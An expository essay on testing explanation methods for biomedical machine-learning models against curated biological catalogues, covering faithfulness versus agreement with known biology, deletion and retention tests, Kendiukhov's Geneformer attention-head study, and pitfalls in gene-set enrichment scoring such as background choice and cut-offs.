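# Using Known Biology to Test Explanations of Biomedical AI Models, and the Risk of Circularity

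## Explanations, curated biological knowledge and how the two are compared

Biomedical researchers train machine-learning models on gene measurements, drug records and patient data, and they often want to know why a model made a particular prediction. An explainer is a method that reports which inputs, internal parts or graph paths a prediction depends on. Its output might be a ranking of genes or a path from a drug through a protein to a disease. To judge the output, researchers commonly compare it with what biologists already know, such as which genes drive a cancer, which proteins belong to a signalling pathway or which protein a drug binds. This knowledge is stored in curated catalogues, which are databases of biological facts that specialists have assembled from the literature or from experiments. A benchmark's reference explanation is the set of genes, pathways or paths that it counts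 as the correct explanation.

### The models and their explainers

The simplest case is a classifier that uses gene expression, the amount of RNA that a tissue makes from each gene. A laboratory can measure this for some 20,000 human genes at once, so each sample becomes a list of some 20,000 numbers, which the classifier turns into a label such as "tumour" or "healthy". An explanation of such a classifier is usually a score for each gene. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call this feature attribution and describe it as the predominant approach in the field. They distinguish local scores, which apply to one sample, from global scores, which apply to the whole model.

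SHAP and integrated gradients are two widely used explainers of this kind. SHAP rests on the Shapley value of game theory. Imagine revealing a sample's genes to the model one at a time, in random order, with typical values standing in for the genes still hidden. A gene's score is the change in the model's output at the moment of its reveal, averaged over all possible orders. The scores of all genes then add up to the gap between the output for this sample and the model's average output. (With 20,000 genes the number of orders is astronomical, so in practice the software approximates.) Integrated gradients start from a baseline sample b, for instance one with every expression value at zero, and move in small steps towards the real sample x. At each step the software computes the gradient, the rate at which the output f changes with each gene. The score of gene i is

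(x_i − b_i) × the average of ∂f/∂x_i along the way.

The choice of baseline affects the scores. *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) warns that different explainers often rank the inputs to the same prediction differently.

A link predictor works on a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities such as drugs, genes and diseases, and whose typed edges are recorded relations between them, such as a drug binding a protein or a protein taking part in a pathway. Developers build these graphs largely from existing databases. *The OREGANO knowledge graph for computational drug repurposing*, a resource for finding new uses for old drugs, draws on a release of the drug database DrugBank with 16,306 drugs and 4,939 targets, and on SIDER, which lists 139,756 drug and side-effect pairs. The predictor learns from existing edges and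 scores missing ones, such as "this drug treats that disease". A useful explanation of why a drug scored well for a disease is a path through the graph or a subgraph (a small group of connected edges), rather than a bare list of genes. An explainer can look for one by deleting edges until the predicted score falls, or by searching for the smallest set of edges that keeps it high.

Single-cell foundation models, of which scGPT and Geneformer are the best known, learn from the expression profiles of millions of individual cells, typically by filling in genes hidden during training. Developers then adapt them to tasks such as naming cell types or predicting the effect of switching off a gene. scGPT and Geneformer are both transformers, the architecture behind language models, with genes in place of words. Their attention weights set how much the internal representation of one gene draws on that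 of every other gene, so each pair of genes has a weight. Some researchers interpret a large weight between a transcription factor (a protein that turns other genes up or down) and a second gene as a sign that the factor regulates that gene.

This reading requires choosing one table of attention weights or averaging several. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, examined a version of Geneformer with 18 layers of 18 attention heads each, which gives 324 separate tables. Chen and colleagues call the reliability of attention as an explanation debatable, and Kendiukhov writes that later studies adopted attention-derived gene networks without rigorous validation.

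### Why a direct answer key is missing

It is hard to know whether one of these outputs is right. A trained network's behaviour depends on a mass of fitted numbers, which cannot be read for an explanation the way a hand-written program's code can. The explanation methods do not define the right answer either. Haufe and colleagues point out that LIME, another popular method for scoring features, was introduced without a definition of which features it should highlight, so the algorithm itself serves as the definition of importance.

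More data would not remove the difficulty, as a small example from the same paper shows. Let Y be the quantity to predict and X₂ a nuisance variable unrelated to Y, and suppose the instrument measures X₁ = Y − X₂. The best linear model gives both inputs equal weight, since X₁ + X₂ = Y. It is unclear whether a correct explanation should include X₂, because the model needs X₂ to recover Y, but X₂ alone carries no information about Y and intervening on it would not change Y. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. In medicine, a disease might be associated with blood pressure but not with age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model would still use age to correct the reading.

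Haufe and colleagues list SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that give suppressors non-zero scores. Whether that is a mistake depends on what one wants to know. If the question is about the model, what matters is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model uses. Comparing an explanation with the catalogues measures biological agreement, which is its overlap with known biology.

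Researchers can work around the lack of ground truth for explanations by using synthetic data. They write the rule that generates the labels, so they know in advance which inputs matter. Chen and colleagues note that tests of faithfulness have relied heavily on synthetic data, but they doubt that it suits much of computational biology, where it doesn't capture the complexity of the real process. They would prefer to test explainers on real data where the mechanism is already known. For example, biologists have established the short DNA patterns to which many transcription factors bind, and an explainer for a DNA model should highlight them.

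For most biomedical predictions, though, nobody knows the whole mechanism. A tumour expresses many genes differently from healthy tissue, and while some of these differences cause the disease, most result from it. A drug may bind several proteins, only one of which matters for the cure. Laboratory experiments can settle individual cases, but a benchmark needs hundreds or thousands of them. Known biology has become the usual substitute mainly because the catalogues already hold that many cases in machine-readable form.

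### What the catalogues record

Reactome describes human biology as a set of reactions. Each entry lists the molecules that go in, the molecules that come out and the proteins that enable or regulate the step. Reactions that share molecules connect to form pathways, such as the breakdown of glucose. *Eight quick tips for using the reactome knowledgebase* (Li, Milacic and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Reactome held 16,423 reactions involving 11,694 of an estimated 20,533 human proteins.

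Reactome's curators look for a small set of authoritative papers that express the current expert consensus, rather than trying to collect every published observation. They prefer to have two or more independent expert views behind a reaction, and they send the result to outside reviewers. *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the curators checked their references against lists of retracted papers, they found 62 such papers, revised 66 reactions and deleted 18.

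KEGG, a Japanese project that dates from 1995, presents similar information as pathway maps. Its curators draw the maps by hand from the published literature, according to Kanehisa Laboratories' *KEGG Database*. Kanehisa Laboratories counted 588 maps in November 2026.

The Gene Ontology is designed differently, around a vocabulary of some 40,000 terms for molecular functions, places in the cell and biological processes. Each entry, or "annotation", attaches one term to the product of one gene and includes a code for the kind of evidence. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of human protein-coding genes have experimental annotations. A reviewed set that also infers a gene's function from its evolutionary relatives covers 84%. A benchmark that accepts any annotation therefore has more reference answers than one that requires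 experiments, but some of them rest on weaker evidence. The consortium also revises the vocabulary, and in three years it added 768 terms and withdrew 4,173.

Lists of disease genes make the narrower claim that a gene plays a part in a given illness. For cancer, a standard list is COSMIC's *Cancer Gene Census*, whose curators admit a gene only if at least two independent studies from different groups show clear patterns of mutation in specified cancers. They do not use statistical analyses of broad genomic data, which keeps the list conservative. COSMIC later divided the list into tiers and, as its *Cancer Gene Census, Hallmarks and the new tier system* explains, reserves the first for genes with documented activity relevant to cancer and evidence that changes to the protein promote the transformation of cells.

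DrugBank is the usual source for drug targets, the proteins on which drugs act. *DrugBank 6.0* (Knox, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports 4,939 distinct targets. New curators train for about two months, follow written protocols and have their entries reviewed by a senior colleague. A target listed in DrugBank is not necessarily the reason the drug works. A separate field records whether the drug's effect is due to that target, and the value can be "unknown". *SCOPE*, a workflow for tracing the mechanisms behind drug screen results, discards targets marked "unknown". A benchmark that keeps them tests whether an explainer finds proteins that may have nothing to do with the treatment.

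TRRUST is a database of gene regulation built specifically as a benchmark for inferred regulatory networks. Han, Shim and colleagues (2015), in *TRRUST*, started with about 20 million abstracts of medical papers and kept the roughly 7.7 million on human biology. Their software then pulled out 57,360 sentences that named a transcription factor and at least one other gene. Curators read 23,409 of these sentences and extracted 8,015 regulatory interactions, each of which a more experienced curator confirmed. A sentence qualified if it reported that the factor binds near the start of the gene, or that a change in the factor's activity alters the gene's expression. The second criterion admits indirect effects, where the factor acts through an intermediary. TRRUST omits any pair that no abstract mentions, so Kendiukhov treats it as a partial record of true regulation.

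All these catalogues are based largely on published papers, and the people who build models use the catalogues too. Aleksander and colleagues mention that AI developers now use the Gene Ontology for both training and verification. Using it for both risks circularity, in which even a bad explainer would be likely to agree with the knowledge it is tested against.

### A tumour classifier and its ten genes

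In a hypothetical comparison, a laboratory trains a classifier to distinguish tumour from healthy tissue using the expression of 20,000 genes. The classifier labels 95 of 100 new samples correctly. The researchers run SHAP on these samples, average the absolute values of each gene's scores, and rank the genes by that average. They then check the top ten against a list of 600 known cancer genes, compiled according to the rules of the Cancer Gene Census, and find that four are on it.

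The list covers 3% of the genes, so ten genes drawn at random would include 0.3 listed genes on average, and would include four or more only about once in 7,000 draws. The laboratory reports that its explainer has recovered known cancer biology.

Of the six genes SHAP identified that are not on the list, three are involved in cell division. Tumours contain many dividing cells, so the expression of these genes rises, which gives a classifier a very useful signal. They are absent because the list records genes that carry characteristic mutations, and a gene's expression can change enormously without any mutation in the gene itself. The classifier had no mutation data. Two more of the six are markers of immune cells that have moved into the tumour. Their signal is also real, but they don't belong on a list of mutated genes either. SHAP may have reported exactly what the model uses for these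 five genes, but the comparison still counts them as errors.

The sixth gene has no cancer literature, so it counts as one miss in the score, whatever the reason for its high rank. It may be a discovery. It may also be a suppressor variable, which the model uses to correct for the amount of fat in a sample. If the laboratory processed its tumour and healthy samples in different weeks, the gene may track the week, and the explainer would have correctly exposed a fault in the model. Or the gene may rank high only because SHAP's approximation is noisy, in which case the model is sound and the error lies in the explainer.

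The four hits are not much easier to interpret. Gene expression levels are often correlated, and an explainer that spreads credit across a correlated group can assign some of it to a well-known cancer gene that the model hardly uses. A simple statistical test for differences in expression, run without the model, might have ranked the same four genes near the top. The score also depends on the date of the list. In its February release, OncoKB (2026), another catalogue of cancer genes, reclassified eight genes that it had listed as both promoters and suppressors of tumours. For two of them, SERPINB3 and SMARCE1, it now finds the evidence insufficient for either label. If one of the laboratory's four hits were such a gene, and the list included only labelled genes, the score would drop to three without any change to the model or the explainer. It is therefore unclear whether the laboratory has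 tested the explainer, the model or the list.

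## What agreement with known biology can show about an explanation

A ranking of genes, such as the one in the tumour example, may identify the genes the model uses, the genes that carry information about the disease, or the genes that cause it. A benchmark built on a list of cancer genes compares the genes the model uses with genes that cause the disease.

### What the model uses, what tracks the disease and what causes it

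The cell-division genes in that example are closely associated with cancer, but their high expression is mostly a result of the tumour. A gene whose mutation starts the tumour may keep the same expression level throughout, and would then not help a classifier that uses only expression data. A suppressor variable improves the model's predictions without itself being associated with the disease.

Haufe and colleagues turn the link with the outcome into a formal requirement, the statistical association property. An explainer has this property if every feature that it marks as important is statistically associated with the outcome. Their main example shows how easily a good model leads an explainer to violate it. Let Z be +1 for a tumour and −1 for healthy tissue, and suppose that the instrument records

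X₁ = Z + H₁ and X₂ = H₂,

where H₁ and H₂ are noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Only X₁ contains anything about the tumour. But X₂ reveals part of the noise in X₁, so the best linear classifier subtracts it, with weights in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂.

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01, so the model gives a column of pure noise about as much weight as the signal.

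An explainer that reports X₂ describes the model correctly but misrepresents the disease, and no single score for X₂ can be correct about both. Haufe and colleagues describe a method called Pattern, which relates a fitted linear model to each input separately and gives X₂ a score of zero. That score would mislead an engineer who wants to know how the predictions would change if the instrument for X₂ broke. Haufe and colleagues therefore want researchers to decide which question an explanation should answer, define a correct answer formally, and only then design the method. They regard the statistical association property as necessary but not sufficient for purposes such as scientific discovery.

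The field's vocabulary blurs these distinctions. Chen and colleagues define faithfulness in relation to the model, but later recommend measuring "the faithfulness of the importance score to prior knowledge", which is agreement with known biology.

### Deletion and retention tests

Researchers can test faithfulness without any catalogue. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label for sample x, and let S be the set of genes that the explanation names. A deletion test replaces the values of the genes in S with neutral ones, such as their averages over the training samples, and measures the drop:

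deletion score = f(x) − f(x with S neutralised).

A retention test keeps S and neutralises everything else:

retention loss = f(x) − f(x with only S kept).

A large deletion score means that the prediction depends on the top-ranked genes, and a small retention loss means that those genes alone are enough to produce it. Suppose the classifier gives a sample a 0.95 probability of being a tumour. If neutralising the ten top-ranked genes lowers this to 0.40, the deletion score is 0.55. If those ten genes alone give a probability of 0.90, the retention loss is 0.05. The same two measures for ten randomly drawn genes serve as a baseline.

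The two tests can disagree. If the model predicts a tumour whenever either of two equivalent genes is high, and the explainer names one of them, keeping only that gene preserves the prediction, but deleting it doesn't change the prediction. The size of S also matters. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explainers of graph neural networks (networks that take a graph as input and update each node from its neighbours), notes that the full input also counts as a faithful explanation. The neutral values are another problem, because a sample with 19,990 genes set to their averages resembles no real tissue, and the model's output for it may be arbitrary. One measure in *BAGEL* addresses this by averaging the model's score over possible values of the features outside the explanation.

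Haufe and colleagues have a more basic complaint about deletion tests. In their example, deleting X₂ is bound to make the classifier worse, so an explainer that highlights X₂ looks faithful. But a deletion test measures what the model depends on, and the model does depend on X₂, so this seems to be a fault only if one reads the result as evidence about the disease.

Agreement and faithfulness can part ways even on synthetic data. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, generated graphs that contain planted shapes, used the shapes as the reference explanation, and ran several explainers on a trained network. They scored agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both the explanation and the key by the number in either. For faithfulness they ran a retention test that kept the top 25% of edges and computed

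unfaithfulness = 1 − exp(−KL(p ‖ q)).

Here p and q are the model's output probabilities for the full and the reduced graph, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × log(p/q) over the labels. The result is 0 if the reduction changes nothing and approaches 1 as the two outputs diverge. (The retention example above would score about 0.02.)

| Explainer | Agreement with the planted shapes (higher is better) | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) |
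|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.271 | 0.548 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.152 | 0.302 |
| Random edges | 0.135 | 0.419 |
| PGExplainer | 0.117 | 0.171 |

SubgraphX's explanations matched the answer key best but were less faithful than random edges. PGExplainer's were the most faithful but matched the key less well than random edges did. When Agarwal and colleagues scored nodes instead of edges, SubgraphX did best on both measures.

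Other evidence is more favorable to agreement. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared agreement with a combined measure of necessity and sufficiency, which are closely related to deletion and retention, and found a strong positive correlation on three datasets. One would expect this correlation wherever the model solves the task in the way the answer key assumes, but usually nobody has checked whether it does.

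### The argument from agreement

Researchers who report that an explainer has recovered known biology seldom spell out why this should count in its favour. The reasoning appears to have three premises:

1. The catalogue entry is true and relevant to the prediction.
2. The model uses it.
3. A faithful explainer would report it.

The explainer did report it, so it is a good explainer.

As it stands the argument is invalid. The premises imply that a faithful explainer would agree with the catalogue, but they leave open whether an unfaithful one would agree too. Bayes' rule makes the gap explicit:

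odds of faithfulness given agreement = prior odds × P(agreement | faithful) / P(agreement | unfaithful).

If faithful explainers agree with the catalogue 80% of the time and unfaithful ones 70%, agreement multiplies the odds that an explainer is faithful by only 1.14. If unfaithful ones agree 5% of the time, it multiplies those odds by 16. The three premises support a high agreement rate for faithful explainers but have no bearing on the rate for unfaithful ones.

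An explainer that ignores the model and always returns the same ten textbook cancer genes would score ten out of ten against a list of known cancer genes, whether the model was a good classifier, a bad one, or an untrained network. The agreement score alone therefore cannot show that the explainer ignores the model. A deletion test usually would, as would replacing the model's fitted weights with random numbers and running the explainer again, since its output would stay the same.

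Some real explainers may resemble this one more than their developers intended. Haufe and colleagues cite findings that explanations of image models often resemble the output of simple edge detectors. In one controlled study, explainers favoured certain image features even when those features had been absent from training. Similarly, an explainer for a gene expression model could favour highly variable genes regardless of how the model uses them. If the catalogue also contains many variable genes, the explainer will agree with it.

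The premises can also fail, because a catalogue entry can be true and still have no bearing on the prediction. Benchmarks have often used MUTAG, a standard set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria, with nitro groups (NO₂) as the reference explanation. The chemistry is sound, and Agarwal and colleagues treat carbon rings with NO₂ or NH₂ groups as valid explanations. But *DT+GNN* (2022) points out that every molecule in MUTAG contains a nitro group, so its presence cannot separate the two labels.

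### When the model takes another route

The assumption that the model uses the catalogued fact is the most fragile of the three. Suppose a hospital froze its healthy samples at once but left its tumour samples on ice for an hour. A few genes respond to the delay, and the classifier learns to use them to identify tumours. It does very well on test samples from the same hospital. A faithful explainer identifies the genes that respond to the delay, but scores zero because none of them is on the cancer list. A worse explainer, which also assigns importance to correlated genes, includes two or three cancer genes and scores higher, even though it hides the classifier's fault.

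*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao et al., 2023) reports an experiment of this sort. Each graph consisted of a small shape, or motif, attached to a larger base graph, and the motif was the intended reason for the label. In a biased version of the data, the type of base graph also predicted the label. A good explanation of a model trained on the biased data should have exposed this bias, but PGExplainer returned much the same explanations as it did for the unbiased model. These explanations still closely matched the motifs, so they would have scored well if judged against them.

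Faber and colleagues had made the general point in 2021, in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. At the time, developers tested explainers for graph neural networks largely on synthetic graphs with a planted motif, which they treated as the correct explanation. Faber and colleagues argued that a model can reach the right label without using the motif. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their objections, which still apply to biomedical benchmarks.

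A model can learn to give one answer by default. For example, a network that must say whether a graph contains a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) or a ring can learn to detect houses and answer "ring" whenever it finds none. *DT+GNN* describes a network of decision trees that did this. Because its rules are readable, one can see that its explanations for houses were correct and that there was nothing to find for rings. Similarly, a tumour classifier that answers "healthy" unless it detects signs of cancer has no genes to report for a healthy sample, so any explainer will lose points on a benchmark that requires some.

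Another problem is that evidence can be redundant, so the model may need only part of the reference explanation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle in the house motif alone led to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole motif. A model that looks only for triangles can therefore predict almost as well, but an explainer that faithfully reports the triangle gets a lower score for omitting the square. The same thing happens in a pathway benchmark when two or three of a pathway's forty genes are enough for the prediction.

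Faber and colleagues also warned about keys that trivial methods can match. If the motif always lies next to the node in question, an explainer that returns the nearest neighbours scores well even though its output doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. They proposed three synthetic benchmarks to avoid these problems.

Synthetic data has not fully solved the problem. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three types of graph network on four synthetic datasets. Every network classified every graph correctly. The researchers then compared the explanations with the official keys by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen node from the key scores higher than a randomly chosen node outside it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

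On a dataset with houses in one class and five-node rings in the other, integrated gradients scored 1.0 for one network and 0.78 for another, called GESN. Fontanesi and colleagues found that the graphs permit a second solution, so the lower score need not mean that the explainer works badly on GESN. Graphs with a ring always average 2 connections per node and graphs with a house 2.08, so a network can classify them by that average without detecting the shape. They wrote a new key of the nodes with more than three connections, which push the average up. Against this key, GESN's explanations scored 1.0 and the other network's fell to 0.41. Three of the four datasets had such a second solution.

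The diagnosis is convincing for these two networks but less clear for the third, which scored 0.89 against the official key and 0.96 against the new one. The keys share some nodes, so a high score does not always identify the rule a network uses. These are also toy graphs whose creators chose the labelling rule, and a tissue sample with 20,000 correlated genes must allow far more ways to predict the same label.

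The remaining assumption is that a faithful explainer would report the entry, and this can fail even when the model uses it. If two genes rise and fall together and the model relies on both, SHAP may split the credit between them so that neither reaches the top ten, and an explainer that searches for the smallest sufficient set may return only one. Both explanations describe the model fairly, but they get different scores.

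### Recovering a hallmark gene as a positive control

The comparison is still useful. Laboratory scientists routinely run a positive control, a sample that should give a known result, to check that an assay works at all. Recovering a hallmark gene can serve the same purpose for an explainer, and I think this use is valuable enough to keep even though the general argument is invalid.

Suppose a classifier predicts from gene expression whether a breast tumour is HER2-positive. Pathologists use this label when the tumour cells carry extra copies of the gene ERBB2 or too much of the protein it encodes. The catalogue entry is therefore true, and relevant almost by definition. The researchers can check by deletion that the model uses ERBB2. If neutralising the gene sharply lowers the predicted probability for HER2-positive samples, and an explainer still ranks it 900th, then either the explainer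 is wrong or the code around it contains an error, such as a mislabelled gene column.

The deletion check matters because tumours that gain extra copies of ERBB2 usually also gain copies of GRB7, which lies beside it on the chromosome, and a model can do nearly as well with GRB7 alone. If the researchers skip the check and ERBB2 is missing from the explanation, they cannot tell whether the explainer is bad or the model relies on GRB7. Failure to recover a known gene is thus informative about the explainer when the model demonstrably depends on that gene and the explainer could not have credited a close substitute instead. Without that evidence, the failure is a reason to investigate the model, which may reveal a problem like the hour on ice.

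Chen and colleagues would use known DNA-binding patterns in much the same way. They cite work on the explainer DeepLIFT in which some methods missed the known patterns for factors that bind cooperatively, so this kind of test can distinguish between explainers. They also warn against showing only the examples that match, and cite BPNet, a network that predicts transcription factor binding, as a case of better practice. Its developers reported all 51 patterns they found and justified which ones they kept.

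However, passing a positive control such as finding ERBB2 shows only that an explainer can detect one very strong signal. It may still be unreliable for the weaker signals further down the ranking, which are the ones a biologist hoping for a discovery cares about.

### Attention heads that match a catalogue of gene regulation

Kendiukhov tested whether agreement with TRRUST, a catalogue of regulatory pairs, identifies the parts of a single-cell model that matter. He scored each of Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well its weights recover those pairs. The average AUROC was 0.58, and the best five heads reached 0.70 to 0.75. By the usual reasoning, the model stores what it has learned about gene regulation in these five heads.

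He then switched heads off and measured how well the model's attention predicted the results of experiments. In these experiments, researchers had silenced 280 genes, one at a time, in the leukaemia cell line K562 and recorded which other genes changed. With all heads in place, the AUROC was 0.704. Removing the 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads that best matched TRRUST left it between 0.701 and 0.704, with no statistically significant loss. Removing 20 random heads caused a small but highly significant drop, to 0.697.

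Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads do not causally contribute to predicting these results. The experiment supports this less firmly than it appears to. Removing 50 random heads did no significant harm, which is odd if random heads matter more. The score of 0.704 is also the score of the attention weights in layer 13. If he read the weights at that layer throughout, removing heads from later layers could not have affected them, because information flows only forward through the network. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the score exactly unchanged. Agreement with TRRUST peaks at layer 15, so some of the best-matching heads are probably in layers too late to affect the score.

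A check on the interventions supports the same conclusion. Kendiukhov flattened the attention of selected heads so that each gene drew equally on all the others. Doing this to the ten heads that best matched TRRUST shifted the model's final output 23 times as much as doing it to ten random heads. He offers this as proof that the interventions took effect. But a deletion test of faithfulness measures the effect on the model's output, and by that standard the matching heads look more important than the random ones. He has shown only that attention can predict the experiments equally well without those heads.

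His comparison with simple statistics is stronger. For each gene, he computed the mean and variance of its expression and the share of cells in which it reads zero. Each statistic alone was better than attention at predicting which genes would change, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.88 against 0.70. None of them depends on which gene the experimenters silenced. A gene whose expression varies a lot is more likely to change after any intervention. Across 559,720 pairs of genes, the three statistics together reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004. Correlation between the expression of two genes did as well as attention, at 0.703.

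The agreement with TRRUST also overstates how well these methods identify specific targets. Some transcription factors have many listed targets, so a method can score well by favouring every pair that involves them. To measure this effect, Kendiukhov rewired the catalogue at random while preserving each gene's number of partners (a degree-preserving null). Scores based on correlated expression reached an AUROC of 0.76 against the real catalogue and 0.69 against the rewired ones, so most of the apparent recovery, 0.19 of the 0.26 above chance, required no correct pairing. For Geneformer's attention, the gap was smaller, at about 0.66 against 0.63.

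The title of his paper attributes the remaining signal to co-expression, but in his supplement the main confounder seems to be how variable or highly expressed each gene is, rather than whether the two genes in a pair rise and fall together. Attention kept 97% of its association with TRRUST when he controlled for the correlation between the two genes, but lost about 76% of its signal above chance when he controlled for the expression statistics of the individual genes.

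The results vary with the cells and the type of experiment. In a line of retinal cells, attention scored clearly higher than correlation (0.75 versus 0.66), but in K562 experiments that activated genes instead of silencing them, it scored lower (0.55 versus 0.65). The data on neurons and T cells covered only seven perturbations each, too few to support a conclusion. Even in the retinal cells, simple statistics scored higher than attention, reaching 0.942 together, and attention again added practically nothing to them.

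Kendiukhov removed heads from only one model, a version of Geneformer, because scGPT has no convenient way to do this. The comparison that produced the 0.76 used 61 catalogued pairs, and 13 of its 18 transcription factors had only one or two targets in the data. He also acknowledges that he had no decisive positive control. Nobody has shown that his procedure would detect causal regulation in a model known to contain it, so some of the negative results could be due to the procedure rather than the model.

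## Building reference explanations from disease genes and pathways

Turning a catalogue into a benchmark involves a series of choices, each of which can change an explainer's score even when its output stays the same. Bioinformaticians met most of these problems years ago when they tested enrichment methods. These statistical procedures take a long list of genes, such as those whose expression differs between patients and healthy people, and look for pathways that contain unusually many of them. Researchers who evaluate explainers now use the same procedures and face the same problems.

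### Choosing and matching the genes

The disease and the catalogue have to fit the model's input data. A list of mutated cancer genes suits a model trained on mutations better than one trained on expression, as the cell-division genes in the tumour example showed. The researcher then sets a threshold for how much evidence a gene needs to be included. A strict threshold gives a short, reliable list but leaves off many real disease genes, which then count as misses. A lenient threshold adds genes that have little evidence linking them to the disease.

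*Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* (2024) describes a careful version of the procedure. The study aimed to identify which gene is responsible when a stretch of DNA is associated with a disease. Its reference genes came from Open Targets, a database that links genes to diseases, and had to be supported by functional experiments or observations, or by expert curation. A gene counted as correct only if both its identifier and the disease code matched the reference entry, so a gene known for asthma did not count in an analysis of diabetes.

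Matching genes by name can fail because gene names change. Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026), in *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, give the example of a widely used DNA methylation chip released in 2016. Within eight years, 3,253 of its 22,588 gene names (14.4%) had changed. If the model uses the old name and the catalogue uses the new one, a correct answer counts as a miss. Spreadsheet software also corrupts some gene names by autocorrecting them. Bora and colleagues recommend using permanent identifiers, such as those of the genome database Ensembl, instead of names.

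### Scoring a ranking

Let N be the number of genes in the background, meaning all the genes that the explainer could have returned. K of them are on the reference list. The researcher takes the k top-ranked genes and finds that x are listed. Then

precision at k = x / k,

hits expected by chance = k × K / N,

fold enrichment = x / (k × K / N).

The hypergeometric test gives the probability of at least x hits if someone drew the k genes at random:

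P(X ≥ x) = the sum, from i = x up to the smaller of k and K, of C(K, i) × C(N − K, k − i) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. (The one-sided Fisher's exact test is the same calculation.)

If 200 of 20,000 ranked genes are on the reference list, chance would put an average of 1 in the top 100, so finding 10 there is a tenfold enrichment. But the laboratory may have used a panel that measures only 5,000 genes, and its designers may have favoured genes with a known role in disease, so that 150 of the 200 are on it. Chance would then put an average of 3 in the top 100, and the same 10 genes would be only about a 3.3-fold enrichment.

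| | Background of 20,000 genes | Background of 5,000 measured genes |
|---|---|---|
| Listed genes | 200 | 150 |
| Listed genes in the top 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected by chance | 1 | 3 |
| Fold enrichment | 10 | 3.3 |
| Probability of ten or more by chance | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 1,300 |

The smaller background is correct because the explainer could not have returned a gene that the model never received. Using the larger one credits the explainer for the panel designers' work in selecting the genes. Likewise, if developers keep only the 2,000 most variable genes before training, those genes are the background. Precision at 100 is 10% in both columns, so it does not reveal the problem alone.

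AUROC measures how well a ranking separates listed from unlisted genes, without needing a cut-off. It can be misleading when listed genes are rare. If the 200 listed genes were spread evenly between ranks 1,001 and 3,000 of 20,000, the AUROC would be 0.90, but a biologist who read the top 1,000 genes would find none of them.

### Backgrounds and cut-offs in practice

The choice of background has large effects on real data. Bora and colleagues note that Ensembl lists about 78,000 human genes, while a typical tissue expresses 12,000 to 20,000 of them at detectable levels. In drug-treated leukaemia cells, they found 207 significant pathways using detected genes as the background. Using all annotated genes gave 601 more, which they count as false positives. In their simulations, the wrong background made some gene sets, including cancer-related ones, falsely significant in all 100 runs. An explainer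 that only returned expressed genes might therefore seem to have found cancer biology.

Readers can seldom check this in published papers. *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues, 2022) screened 186 articles and found that 95% of the analyses of this type lacked an appropriate background or did not describe one.

Some popular programs make the opposite error. They silently drop every background gene that the catalogue places in no category, which makes the background too small and understates the enrichment. *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis* (Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora, 2024) found that this error affects small catalogues most. The KEGG collection used in the paper covers 2,727 genes, against 19,428 for the Gene Ontology. Across seven data sets, the sets of significant KEGG pathways before and after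 correcting the error had an average Jaccard index of only 0.48.

The cut-off k is just as arbitrary, since a SHAP ranking has no natural boundary between important and unimportant genes. Enrichment studies have usually taken the genes that pass a significance threshold, but the resulting lists can differ greatly in length. Nguyen, Shafi and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying significantly impacted pathways*, found that common thresholds left no genes in 21 of 75 data sets and more than 1,000 in one, so they took 400 from each. Bora and colleagues suggest 700 to 900 genes, far more than the ten or twenty that papers on explainers tend to display. Trying several values of k and reporting only the best inflates the score, so researchers should fix k in advance or report the results for every value they try.

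The hypergeometric test also assumes that genes enter the top list independently, but genes in the same pathway tend to rise and fall together, so an explainer that spreads credit over correlated genes will move several of them up the ranking at once. How much this matters is disputed. Nguyen and colleagues ran Fisher's test on more than 2,000 artificial data sets made only of healthy samples, where there was nothing to find, and the p-values were skewed towards zero for 137 of 150 pathways, though they counted even a slight skew. Tarca, Bhatti and Romero (2013), in *A Comparison of Gene Set Analysis Methods*, shuffled the labels of patients and controls and found 2.5% false positives where there should have been 1%. That excess is too small to explain a result of one in 16 million.

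### What pathway membership adds

A pathway benchmark can include genes that work closely with a disease gene but are missing from a disease-gene list. If two explainers name different genes involved in copying DNA, both have identified cell division, and a pathway benchmark can match both to that process. It would also count cell-division genes that a list of mutated genes leaves out. The researcher either uses the members of one relevant pathway as the reference list, or tests the top genes against every pathway in a catalogue to see which pathways are over-represented.

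Testing every pathway makes chance findings likely. Bora and colleagues ran an enrichment test on random genes and found an average of 10.4 significant Reactome pathways at p < 0.01. Correcting for the number of tests reduced the average to 0.02.

Pathways also overlap. The gene AKT1 is involved in many signalling routes and appears in dozens of KEGG maps, so a single hit supports all of them. *Avoiding the pitfalls of gene set enrichment analysis with SetRank* (2017) presents an algorithm that discards a pathway if its significance comes only from genes it shares with another. Without such a step, a laboratory can report five recovered pathways based on the same six genes.

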